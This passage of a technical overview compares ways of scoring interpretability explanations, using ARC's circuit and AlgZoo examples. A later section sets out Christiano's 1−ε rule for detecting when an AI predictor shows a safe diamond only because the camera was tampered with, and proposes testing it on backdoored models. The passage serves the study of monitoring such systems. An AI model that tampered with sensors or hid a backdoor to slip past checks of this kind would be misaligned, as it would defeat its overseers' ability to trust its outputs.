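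Another difficulty is that Hilton knew in advance that the circuit always outputs TRUE, whereas nobody can try every input to a large network. A reader suggested starting with what sampling can show, and Hilton agreed. For example, sampling might show that a model does something harmful on fewer than one in a million inputs. Researchers would look for the explanation of this fact with the lowest total surprise, then work out what it implies for untested inputs. If they knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, the 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total surprise of those in the table. They could then use it to show that the output is always TRUE.

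### Why an OR gate costs one bit

The surprise of each observation depends on a reference class, which is the set of networks the explanation might have had to describe, with their probabilities. In Hilton's reference class, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each connection has a NOT with probability 1/2. An OR at the end therefore has a probability of 1/2 and a surprise of 1 bit. The whole pattern occurs in one of every 2^23 circuits in the class, so its surprise is 23 bits.

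Other reference classes would give different bit counts. If there were four equally common kinds of gate, specifying the final OR would take 2 bits. If 70% of connections had a NOT, specifying the pattern of NOTs would take about 15.5 bits instead of 15. The third explanation in the table would then total about 107.7 bits, which is worse than the second explanation's 107.25.

When a reader asked why an OR gate counted as only one bit, Hilton conceded that considering only ANDs and ORs was somewhat arbitrary, and said this was one of the obstacles to making surprise accounting precise. ARC was preparing a paper on the subject, but he said the core issue remained unresolved. ARC also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use "subjective" ones without exact probabilities.

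### Later work on the reference class

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies one setting with an obvious reference class, the random, untrained networks described earlier. Their weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, so we know exactly what the alternatives are and how probable each one is.

The method also makes the assumption of no further structure precise. Each unit adds up many small contributions, so the method starts by treating the sum as if it followed a bell curve. For example, if the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a unit that replaces negative values with 0 has an average output of about 0.4. More accurate versions also track how pairs of units vary together, then groups of three, and so on.

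Trained weights no longer look like typical draws from that bell curve. ARC has suggested looking for a more structured distribution from which they would be typical. For Hilton's circuit, this could be the distribution produced by the recipe he used to build it, which chooses the top half at random, negates it to get the bottom half, and joins the two with an OR. His circuit is typical of circuits made this way, though unusual among all circuits of its size.

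ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The structure that matters might then be in the result rather than in the weights.

Sophistication, a related concept, measures how much structure an object has. It is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the object is typical. A random string of digits would take many bits to write out, but its sophistication is near zero because "it's random" describes everything important about it.

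The description also has to be practical. A short program and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, but running that program means repeating the whole training. ARC suggests that an explanation might need a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. In this 2026 overview, a researcher speaking only for himself called these ideas half-baked and said that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. The choice of reference class for trained networks is therefore still unresolved.

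### How this differs from minimum description length

The reader who asked about the OR gate also thought surprise accounting sounded much like MDL. Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. MDL is a way to choose a model for some data. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, all TRUE, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE, or "a or (not a)" if the circuit must consist of gates. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the goal is to explain why it always outputs TRUE.

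MDL could also describe the circuit itself instead of its outputs. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 connections, so listing each gate's kind and whether each connection has a NOT takes 45 bits. Someone who knows the full pattern needs to list only 22 of these, because the other 23 follow from it. Surprise accounting adds these same 23 bits to the total for the pattern. A pattern in the circuit therefore shortens the description under MDL, apart from the bits needed to state it, but in surprise accounting it adds bits that have to be justified by making the behavior less surprising.

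For example, suppose the circuit also had 20 gates that weren't connected to its output. Mentioning that all 20 were ANDs would shorten the description of the circuit by nearly 20 bits. In surprise accounting, it would add 20 bits to the total without explaining anything about the output.

### A trained network with ten weights

ARC applied surprise accounting to a trained network in *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks it released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most have learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

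These networks read the list one number at a time. After each number, every internal unit takes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the units, and replaces a negative result with 0. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position from the units' values, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest network that ARC analyzes has ten weights and two units. It reads two numbers, x and y, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC's explanation works as follows:

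1. Rescale the units so that the weights on the incoming numbers are +1 and −1. The rescaled network gives exactly the same answers.
2. Look at the signs of all ten weights, and at whether each of the four weights between units is larger or smaller than 1 in size. From these it follows that the second position's score minus the first's always has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive.
3. The values of a and b depend on which units are at zero. This divides the possible inputs into six regions. Four of them lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and there it is enough to check which of a and b is larger.
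4. The other two regions contain the line x = y, so a and b should be equal there. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, or 2^11.

| What ARC checked | Checks | Bits per check | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the weights | 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| Whether weights between units are larger or smaller than 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 bits |
| Which of a and b is larger, away from the line | 4 | 1 | 4 bits |
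| Whether a and b agree, near the line | 2 | 11 | 22 bits |
| **Total** | | | **40 bits** |

Agreement to within 1 part in 2,048 would happen by chance about once in 2,048 times, so each of the last two checks adds 11 bits of surprise. The rescaling adds none because it doesn't depend on the particular weights, and the formula adds no more because it follows from the first 14 checks. The small difference between a and b implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains.

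ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed 40 bits of selection to find the network. The analysis also showed how to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. When the inputs are 3 and then 5, this version's two units end at max(0, 5 − 3) = 2 and max(0, 3 − 5) = 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly chooses the first.

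The 40-bit total also depends on a reference class, because the calculation treats a weight as equally likely to be larger or smaller than 1. If only one weight in ten were larger than 1, the two large weights here would take 3.3 bits each and the two small ones 0.15 bits each, raising the total to about 43 bits.

### Why checking every region fails in deeper networks

The next network has 32 weights and four units, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC didn't think checking every region was enough here, so it used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce both the calculation and the surprise. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. A version ARC built by hand from the analysis is right 99.99% of the time.

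Each additional number in the list passes the units' values through another round of weighted sums, which can divide each region into several new ones, so the number of regions grows exponentially. If it quadrupled each time, there would be more than a million regions after ten numbers. Even at 1 bit per region, an explanation based on checking every region would contain over a million bits of surprise.

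The largest network in this family that ARC has studied closely has 432 weights and takes ten numbers as input. If each weight takes 32 bits, the entire network can be written down in 13,824 bits, so training can't have fixed more bits than that. Most of the million surprises would therefore have to be connected in some way that the explanation had missed.

### Five units out of sixteen

ARC instead looked for meaningful units in the 432-weight network, and worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 units compute. The table shows their values after the network reads 4, 9, 2 and 7.

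| Unit | Approximate value | After 4, 9, 2, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number is below the maximum | 2 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the number just before the latest | 2 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the number two before the latest | 0 |

Unit 1 ignores the 9 in this example, and its value of 0 means that 7 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Unit 7 shows that 7 is not the largest overall, so 7 must be the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that extends this idea to all ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 units, while the trained network has only 16 and is right 95.3% of the time, so the trained network must be doing something at least partly different.

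Most of the other 11 units have many more connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units. ARC can't estimate the network's accuracy from what it knows without accounting for these errors and for the other units. Its findings about the five units therefore aren't yet an explanation that surprise accounting could score.

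ARC expects that a successful explanation would combine this kind of analysis with the symmetries and region checks used for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to produce most of it. ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

### Progress since January 2026

Two readers soon took up the challenge. One found that a simple formula fits the values of four units well. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. That reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

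Keane found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that interference from the other eight causes its mistakes. Keane also found that removing almost any unit badly damages accuracy, so the 11 unidentified units can't simply be irrelevant.

Hilton asked whether Keane's account could produce an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deriving the correlations between units from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are at zero at each step after a large number arrives, and found that this pattern is quite stable. Once the pattern is known, the rest of the calculation consists only of weighted sums, which makes the network's later steps much easier to analyze. Keane had not yet used this analysis to estimate the network's accuracy.

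ARC has since concentrated on random networks, hoping to adapt its methods to the changes that each training step makes. When it announced a contest for better methods later in 2026, ARC wrote that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". The contest also starts with random networks, each with eight hidden layers of 256 units.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that each further level of detail their method tracks (pairs of units, then groups of three, and so on) multiplies the squared error by a factor roughly proportional to the number of layers divided by the number of units per layer. In the contest's networks, this ratio is 8/256, so each level would make the squared error about 32 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. With 128 layers of the same width, each level would only halve the error,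 while the computation required would still grow steeply with each level.

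## How the four measures rank the same explanations

Two of the measures give percentages, where higher is better, and the other two give bits, where lower is better.

| Measure | Unit | What it charges for | Trivial explanation with a perfect or near-perfect score | Chosen by hand | Does it test the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Percent of a gap | Performance lost under ablation | The whole network, with nothing ablated | Behavior, inputs, baseline, type of ablation | Only which parts are enough for the outputs |
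| Causal scrubbing | Percent of a gap | Performance lost under the swaps a hypothesis permits | Every node represents the entire input | Behavior, inputs, baseline, both graphs and the mapping | Yes, except for the steps inside a node |
| Description length | Bits | Stating the explanation and correcting its errors | A one-word command that runs the network, if the language has one | What to reproduce, precision, language | Only if the record includes activations or weights |
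| Surprise accounting | Bits | Coincidences in the explanation and surprise that remains | An empty explanation, if every network in the reference class shows the behavior | Behavior, inputs, reference class | Yes, because the estimate has to follow from the network's structure |

An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations. Much of the disagreement between the four measures comes from how much each one compares besides the outputs.

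### Ablating the always-TRUE circuit

ARC scored its always-TRUE circuit only in bits. The ablation scores below are new calculations for comparison, not ARC's.

The circuit's bottom half always gives the opposite of its top half, and a final OR joins the two, so the output is always TRUE. Let p be the share of the 256 inputs on which the top half is TRUE. Suppose someone has noticed the OR but thinks the two halves are unrelated. We can test this explanation by running each half on its own random input. The output is then FALSE only when both halves are FALSE, which has probability 1 − p for the top half and p for the bottom half. The circuit therefore gives the right output on a share 1 − p(1 − p) of runs, or about 75% if p is near 1/2.

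Turning this accuracy into a percentage recovered requires a baseline, and three reasonable baselines give three different results:

| Baseline | Its accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each output | 50% | (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 50% |
| Two halves with independent inputs | 75% | (75 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 0% |
| The circuit's own outputs, shuffled | 100% | 0 / 0, undefined |

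Shuffling has no effect because every output is TRUE. The parentheses study used shuffling as its baseline, which can't be used to score a behavior that never varies.

A similar problem affects an example in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*. A program receives two bits and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing leaves the average error at about 0.5, which the paper counts as 100% of the loss recovered. But shuffling the labels also gives an error of 0.5, so there was no gap between the program's error and the shuffled error to recover.

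The circuit's score also depends on p, although the two halves are opposites whatever p is. If the top half consisted entirely of ANDs, it would be TRUE on only one input in 256. Running the halves on independent inputs would then give the right output 99.6% of the time, for a score of 99.2% against coin flips. Ignoring the relationship between the halves would barely lower the score, even though that relationship is why the output is always TRUE. Under surprise accounting, the explanation that mentions only the OR would still total 107.25 bits, compared with 23 for the full explanation.

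Redwood Research's causal scrubbing algorithm runs both halves on the same random input if the hypothesis is only that neither half matters. The halves then stay opposite, and accuracy is 100%. The algorithm gives them independent inputs only if the hypothesis lists each half as its own node that carries no information. Accuracy is then 50% against coin flips, although the two hypotheses would sound almost the same in conversation.

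The true explanation is that the top half computes some value t, the bottom half computes "not t", and the OR combines them. Scrubbing may then replace each half's value only with that half's value on inputs that have the same t. Accuracy stays at 100%, as it should.

Whoever runs this test has to supply a rule for t so that the algorithm can determine which inputs share a value. The top half has seven gates, each an AND or an OR, and 14 connections that may each carry a NOT, so the rule takes 21 bits to state. Scrubbing doesn't count the rule's length in its score, so a table of all 256 values of t would score the same as the 21-bit rule.

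Surprise accounting doesn't count any bits for the rule either, but for a better reason. The output would always be TRUE whatever the top half computed, so the explanation doesn't need t's definition. Its 23 bits are for the ways in which the bottom half and the final gate have to fit the top half. Causal scrubbing requires t's definition but adds no penalty for it, or for the fit between the halves, which is what explains the output.

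One informal proposal would add a penalty to scrubbing by counting the swaps that a hypothesis forbids. With no hypothesis, each half of the circuit could take its value from any of 256 inputs. If p is near 1/2, the true explanation leaves each half about 128 inputs, for a penalty of 1 bit per half. A hypothesis that forbids all swaps leaves one input per half, for a penalty of 8 bits per half. Both hypotheses score 100% on accuracy, but the true explanation has a total penalty of about 2 bits, compared with 16 bits for the hypothesis that forbids all swaps. This would quantify Redwood Research's preference for more specific hypotheses, though the rule for t would still carry no penalty.

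### Converting lost performance into bits

Some months after the causal scrubbing work came out, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that he had thought he knew how to interpret its percentages, but was "actually pretty confused about this". He could say what the test did to the network, but not whether a given score meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. For a language model's loss, converting the score into bits at least shows how much the explanation leaves out.

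Researchers usually calculate this loss with natural logarithms, so it is in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. If the baseline's loss is 4 nats per token higher than the full network's, and an explanation recovers 95% of the gap, the remaining 5% is 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per token. Over a million tokens, that comes to about 289,000 bits.

A receiver needs 0.29 more bits per token to reconstruct the text with the ablated network's predictions than with the full network's. These extra bits are much like the corrections in a two-part code. But loss recovered doesn't count the bits needed to state the explanation, and counting them can change which explanation ranks first.

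Suppose a rival explanation recovers 97% of the same gap but takes 50,000 more bits to state. The rival scores better on loss recovered. Its two extra percentage points reduce the loss by 0.08 nats, or 0.115 bits, per token, which offsets the extra 50,000 bits only after about 433,000 tokens. The original explanation therefore scores better on description length for a record of 100,000 tokens, but the rival scores better for a million.

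The conversion requires a loss that measures surprise, as a language model's does. An accuracy, a squared error or a margin between two names needs an added way of turning it into probabilities before it can be expressed in bits. The conversion also requires the size of the gap, since "95% recovered" alone could mean a shortfall of 0.01 bits per token or 1 bit per token.

With resampling ablation, the average loss can also overstate the corrections. Suppose the ablated network gives the right token a probability of 90% on half the random draws and 10% on the other half. Its average loss is about 1.7 bits. A receiver who first averaged the predictions would give the token a probability of 50% and need only 1 bit.

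Loss in bits measures errors in predicting the text, which may differ greatly from errors in describing the network. Suppose the next token in a text is always equally likely to be A or B. The network gives A a probability of 80% every time, while an explanation says that it gives A 20%. Both have an average loss of 1.32 bits, because each gives the actual next token a probability of 80% half the time and 20% the other half. The explanation therefore matches the network's loss exactly, even though it gets the network's preference backwards.

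The mistake shows up if the record consists of tokens generated by the network, 80% of which are A. Encoding these with the explanation's predictions takes 1.2 more bits per token than encoding them with the network's own. On text that the network generates, the increase in loss equals the average number of extra bits. On ordinary text, researchers can get the same kind of number by comparing the two sets of predictions directly. If they compare only the losses, they learn how well the explanation accounts for the network's success at predicting text. That may be what they wanted to know, but they can't treat it as the number of extra bits needed to reproduce the network's behavior.

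Gauderis and colleagues also use a two-part code for explanations, but they set a limit on the errors and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than adding the two parts. They do this because adding makes sense when the data are noisy and some errors aren't worth fixing, and a trained network has no such noise, since anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what it does.

The choice of error limit can reverse a ranking. For addition modulo 113, the explanation in terms of waves took about 2,400 bits including corrections, compared with 87,000 for the table of answers. But the wave explanation was assumed to get 1% of answers wrong, so if no errors were allowed, only the table would pass.

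### The network as its own explanation

An explanation that copies the whole network would get 100% on loss recovered, because it leaves nothing to ablate. It would also get 100% on causal scrubbing if every node represented the entire input.

Description length counts every bit of the copy. Listing the kinds of gates and the NOTs in the always-TRUE circuit takes 45 bits, compared with 256 for a table of its outputs, so by this measure the circuit is a fairly good description of its own behavior. The sentence "it always outputs TRUE" may be even shorter, depending on the language. But if the record also includes what every gate does on every input, the sentence no longer helps much, and the 45-bit list is very short for how much it describes.

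Surprise accounting is harder to apply to the copy. The list contains 45 bits of surprise in Hilton's reference class, and that seems to be the total, because the outputs can be calculated from the list. But ARC counts running the circuit on every input as 256 separate surprises, because the calculation doesn't explain why each output should be TRUE.

The two totals can't both be right, and they differ on whether a long calculation counts as an explanation of its result. ARC's argument about its 432-weight network suggests how to understand the larger total. A circuit that takes only 45 bits to specify can't contain 256 unrelated coincidences, so most of the surprises must have a common cause that the calculation doesn't reveal. Under either total, the copy scores worse than the 23-bit explanation, while both get perfect scores on loss recovered and scrubbing.

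An explanation can also be trivial because it is too vague. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component. They therefore require an explanation to contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct each component it covers, to within a set tolerance. A full copy of the network meets this requirement, so they still need the preference for simplicity to rule it out.

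A small error in one component can grow in later ones, even if it is within the tolerance. If an error of 0.01 passes through ten steps that each double it, the final error is about 10. Getting every component right guarantees the right output if the tolerance is zero, but with any other tolerance, researchers also have to check how errors combine.

### A short rule that misses rare cases

A hypothetical network answers YES on all but 100 of a million inputs. On those 100, a detector switches on and makes the network answer NO. The short rule "it always answers YES" is right 99.99% of the time, but it leaves out the detector, which is the only interesting part of the network.

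Researchers could test the short rule by fixing the detector at "off". The ablated network then makes 100 errors. Coin flips would make 500,000 errors, so the rule recovers 99.98% of the accuracy against that baseline. Shuffling the network's outputs gives only about 200 errors, because nearly all the outputs are YES. The rule recovers 50% of the accuracy against this second baseline.

The short rule scores lower with causal scrubbing. The rule leaves the detector out, so the algorithm gives the detector values from other inputs. The detector then usually stays off on the 100 inputs where it should be on, and switches on for about 100 others where it should be off. This causes about 200 errors, as many as shuffling, so the rule scores 0% against the shuffled baseline. Changing only the ablation and baseline therefore lowers the rule's score from almost perfect to zero.

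Description length compares the number of bits needed to list the exceptions with the number needed to describe the detector. Identifying 100 exceptions among a million inputs takes about 1,470 bits. If describing the detector takes 2,000 bits, the short rule with its list is the better explanation. But if the record covers ten million inputs, with 1,000 exceptions, the list takes about 14,700 bits, and the explanation that describes the detector is better. The number of exceptions in the record matters more here than how rare they are.

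Surprise accounting could rank the explanation with the detector higher even on the smaller record. Much of the detector's description might be algebra, which makes it longer but adds no surprise. Suppose the detector works because 300 weights happen to have the right signs, at 1 bit each. Including the detector would add 300 bits of surprise and remove nearly all of the 1,470 bits for the unexplained exceptions. Both explanations would still have to account for the usual answer of YES, so that part of the total doesn't affect the comparison.

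All of this assumes that the behavior to explain is the network's answer to each input. If the behavior is only that the network answers YES at least 99.9% of the time, an explanation scores no better on any of the four measures for mentioning the detector's rare activations. If the record contains no exceptions, like the vault data without tampering, there is nothing to correct, so describing the detector cannot shorten the code. The description might still matter for surprise accounting, because someone who derives YES from the weights may have to explain why the detector stayed off.

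### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

The measures conflict more sharply on the network that adds modulo 113. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" gets every answer right, while the waves in the earlier example get 99% right. If we replace the network's answers with each explanation's answers, the rule recovers 100% of the gap above random guessing and the waves recover 99%. Description length also favors the rule if the record contains only final answers, even though the network doesn't use that rule to compute them.

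Causal scrubbing gives the same result as long as the rule is a single node that covers the whole network, because the rule then includes no claims about internal steps that scrubbing can test. Suppose someone instead gives the steps of ordinary addition their own nodes, including one for whether the total is at least 113, and pairs that node with some activation. Scrubbing may then replace the activation with its value on any other input whose total is also at least 113. If the activation carries information about the waves, the replacement will usually carry the wrong information, so the network's answers will get worse and the false rule will fail the test.

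Surprise accounting would probably rank the rule last. This estimate uses ARC's method but isn't ARC's own. The rule doesn't explain why these particular weights produce the right answers, so each of the 12,769 answers is as surprising as a correct guess among 113 possibilities, or 6.82 bits. The total is about 87,000 bits, the same as for the table. The waves could do much better because they connect patterns in the weights to the answers, though their total would depend on how many coincidences in the weights they require.

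Checking the intermediate steps may not be enough to reject the false rule, because a flexible map from activations to steps can make a false account look right, as it did for the "a and b" network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly concludes that if the map is completely unconstrained, every network that satisfies some minimal assumptions implements every algorithm.

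*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* demonstrated this by applying flexible maps to language models with random, untrained weights. These models can't choose the right name in a sentence, yet the maps reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions, which test the intermediate steps.

Researchers often avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't do much computation themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that without this restriction, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

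One option, based on a two-part code, is to include the map's length in the length of the explanation. With an untrained network, the map has to supply essentially the whole algorithm, so the explanation is no shorter than the algorithm would be without the network. With a trained network that does compute the algorithm's steps, a short map might be enough. But the map's length depends on the language used to write it. A language that makes linear maps short and other maps long would build in much the same assumption as allowing only linear maps, although a nonlinear map could still give a shorter total if it saved enough bits elsewhere.

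## When an explanation is good enough

A score can show whether an explanation is good enough only if someone has chosen a passing mark. The work described so far suggests five possible standards:

- The explanation recovers at least a fixed percentage of the loss, such as 99%.
- It accounts for all but a small share ε of the behavior, with ε larger than the share that comes from bad reasons such as camera tampering.
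- No other explanation has lower total surprise.
- Its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.
- It predicts the behavior at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

A threshold for a good enough explanation should ideally meet three conditions: there is a reason for setting it where it is, researchers can calculate whether an explanation reaches it, and the result stays the same if they change the inputs, the baseline or the language. None of the five meets all three.

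### A fixed percentage of loss recovered

A fixed percentage is the easiest standard to check, because it requires only the losses of the full network, the ablated network and the baseline. But nothing about a network makes 99% a better threshold than 95% or 99.9%. Whether an explanation passes also depends on the baseline. The explanation that scored 95% against one baseline and 75% against another would pass a 90% threshold only with the first.

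Changing the inputs can also change whether an explanation counts as good enough. Suppose an explanation recovers 99.5% of the gap on ordinary text but only 20% on legal contracts, and the gap is the same size for both. The overall score is 98.7% if contracts make up 1% of the data, but about 60% if they make up half.

Researchers could instead set the threshold based on what they want the explanation to include. To guarantee that it includes the earlier mechanism that helps on only one token in a thousand, the threshold would have to be above 99.95%. Even the GPT-4 autoencoder, at 98.2%, would fall short. An explanation could also miss a threshold that strict because of small errors unrelated to the rare mechanism.

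### Christiano's 1 − ε rule

Paul Christiano's proposal for the vault also works backward from a purpose, which is to notice when the diamond appears on camera for a bad reason. ARC describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Explain why the predictor so often shows a safe diamond on the training inputs.
2. Choose an ε larger than the share of these predictions that comes from tampering or any other bad reason.
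3. Consider the sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and drop the rest. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior in training.
4. When the predictor shows a safe diamond on a new input, work out how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the minimum.
5. If the minimum is low, treat the prediction as suspicious.

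The rule takes the minimum because nobody knows which mechanisms are bad. The bad ones add up to less than ε, so the sub-explanation with all the good mechanisms and none of the bad ones must pass. If a prediction depends entirely on tampering, this sub-explanation accounts for none of it, so the minimum is zero.

Here is an invented example with ε set at 0.1%:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share in training | Share left without it | Can a passing sub-explanation drop it? |
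|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | 95% | 5% | No |
| A guard stops a thief | 4.9% | 95.1% | No |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 0.06% | 99.94% | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.04% | 99.96% | Yes |

If a guard stops a thief on a new input, every passing sub-explanation accounts for the prediction, so the rule accepts it. The rule correctly flags tampering, but it also flags the cleaner. When each prediction has a single cause, as in this simple case, the rule flags every mechanism with a share of ε or less, whether good or bad.

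ARC gives an extreme example of such a false alarm. Suppose a billion kinds of object permanence contribute equally to the behavior, and ε is one in a billion. Dropping any one kind leaves exactly 1 − ε of the behavior, so the other 999,999,999 form a passing sub-explanation. If a new prediction depends only on the dropped kind, this sub-explanation accounts for none of it. The rule therefore treats each of the billion kinds like tampering, even though all of them are harmless.

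ARC considers this problem manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε. If ε were half a billionth, a sub-explanation could not omit any kind and still pass, but tampering would then have to be rarer than half a billionth in the training data. Another remedy is to have the AI system produce many plans that succeed for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions. If researchers judged these plans together, dropping one kind would leave only about a billionth of the total effect unexplained, but if 1% of the plans relied on tampering, dropping tampering would leave 1% unexplained.

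It is hard to know whether ε is large enough. If people inspect 3,000 random training cases and find no tampering, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of tampering is below 0.1%. They would need to inspect about 3 billion cases to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion. Inspections also find only tampering that people can recognize, and people can't recognize the kind in the vault story.

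### Which sub-explanations to allow

The 1 − ε rule fails if people can define sub-explanations however they like. For example, "the full explanation, except on this new input" would account for all of the behavior in training and none of the new prediction. Any new input could be excluded this way, so the rule would flag all of them. ARC therefore wants the choice of a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad.

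Even then, the same prediction could pass or fail depending on how someone divides the explanation into terms. "Atoms stay where they are" is one mechanism with a large share. Someone could also describe it as a billion mechanisms, one for each small region of the vault, and each of these might have a share below ε.

ARC considers false alarms more severe when a change in the inputs causes them. For example, if training included no attempted thefts, the rule may flag a clever new defense against a thief as it would flag tampering.

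ARC's possible fix uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. A sub-explanation would have to account for a fraction 1 − ε of this agreement in training and for each sensor's reading on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that do both, the rule would select the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new input.

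If a clever defense saved the diamond, any explanation of the camera's reading must include the step from the defense to the diamond's safety. Any explanation of the training data must already include the step from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors. Together these steps explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the rule accepts it. If a thief tampered with both sensors, a sub-explanation can include the tampering's effect on each reading without including the reason the two readings agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the rule flags the input. ARC thought this approach might work for simple kinds of explanation, but put it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

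The calculation could also be difficult. Forty overlapping mechanisms have about a trillion sub-explanations, although a clever method might not have to check them all. The larger obstacle is the first step, producing the full explanation, which nobody can yet do for a large predictor.

ARC suggested testing the approach on backdoors, where someone has secretly trained a model to behave differently when a trigger appears in the input. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily check whether a method flags the right ones.

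### No explanation with lower total surprise

Under another standard, an explanation is good enough if no other explanation of the same behavior has lower total surprise. This standard is less demanding for networks with less structure to find, so even a lookup table can pass.

In an example from ARC, a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on about 49% of the possible inputs. There are more than 10^30 inputs, so if the outputs were independent coin flips, their average would almost never be that far from 50%. Now suppose someone discovers that only the first 10 bits affect the output. That leaves only 1,024 distinct cases. In more than a quarter of attempts, 1,024 coin flips come up heads 49% of the time or less, so the circuit's average needs no further explanation.

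If the behavior to explain is the output in each of the 1,024 cases, and those outputs have no pattern, the best possible explanation is a table with about 1,024 bits of surprise. That table would still score badly on any standard that required a short account.

Finding a better explanation can prove that an explanation fails this standard, but showing that no better one exists is much harder. Suppose a cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit key produced the table. Pointing out the key would reduce the total surprise from 1,024 bits to about 128. Without the key, no practical test would distinguish this table from a random one, so someone could search for a better explanation, find none, and wrongly conclude that the original meets the standard.

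ARC's 23-bit explanation of the always-TRUE circuit fails because a weaker claim about the gates reduces the total to about 18.9 bits. Nobody has shown that 18.9 bits is the minimum. The ranking of explanations can also change with the reference class, as it did for that circuit when NOTs became more common. Changing the inputs changes the behavior being explained, so the explanations have to be compared again.

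In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a reason to keep looking for an explanation when a result still seems surprising. He cites what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle", the belief that surprising patterns in mathematics have explanations. Christiano says people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind, such as a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when they expected it to work 1% of the time. Researchers can't tell from this history when they have looked long enough.

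### Full understanding and bits of optimization

ARC calls an explanation a "full understanding" if its total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimization that selected the network. If one in 1,024 untrained networks would do as well as the trained one, selecting the trained network took 10 bits of optimization.

The comparison makes sense because selection limits how many coincidences we should expect. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 random networks can easily find one with a one-in-1,024 coincidence, but probably not one with a one-in-a-million coincidence. If an explanation of the chosen network contains 20 bits of surprise, selection can't account for all of them. Some of the apparent coincidences probably have a common cause that the explanation missed.

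ARC didn't measure the optimization for the ten-weight network, whose explanation totaled 40 bits. If the optimization is also 40 bits, about one random ten-weight network in 1.1 trillion would perform as well as that one. Researchers could test this by generating trillions of random ten-weight networks, but the same test would be infeasible for much larger networks.

ARC instead uses the size of the weights as an upper limit, which is 13,824 bits for the 432-weight network at 32 bits per weight. The true number could be far lower. If rounding each weight to 8 bits left the accuracy unchanged, the limit would drop to 3,456 bits.

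The same calculation gives the ten-weight network a limit of 320 bits, eight times ARC's total. If that ratio also held for the larger network, which is only a guess, its optimization would be about 1,700 bits. An explanation with 5,000 bits of surprise would then be well under the limit but far from a full understanding, so staying under the limit is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be good enough.

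### Estimating the chance of drawing a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) tries to measure something close to bits of optimization for Pythia 31M, a language model with roughly 31 million weights. It estimates the chance that weights drawn from the distribution used to start the model's training would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model, with an average divergence of less than 0.01 nats. The estimate is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits.

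The method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and finds how far the weights can move in that direction before the predictions change too much. It repeats this in many directions to estimate the volume of weights that give similar predictions, then calculates the probability from that volume.

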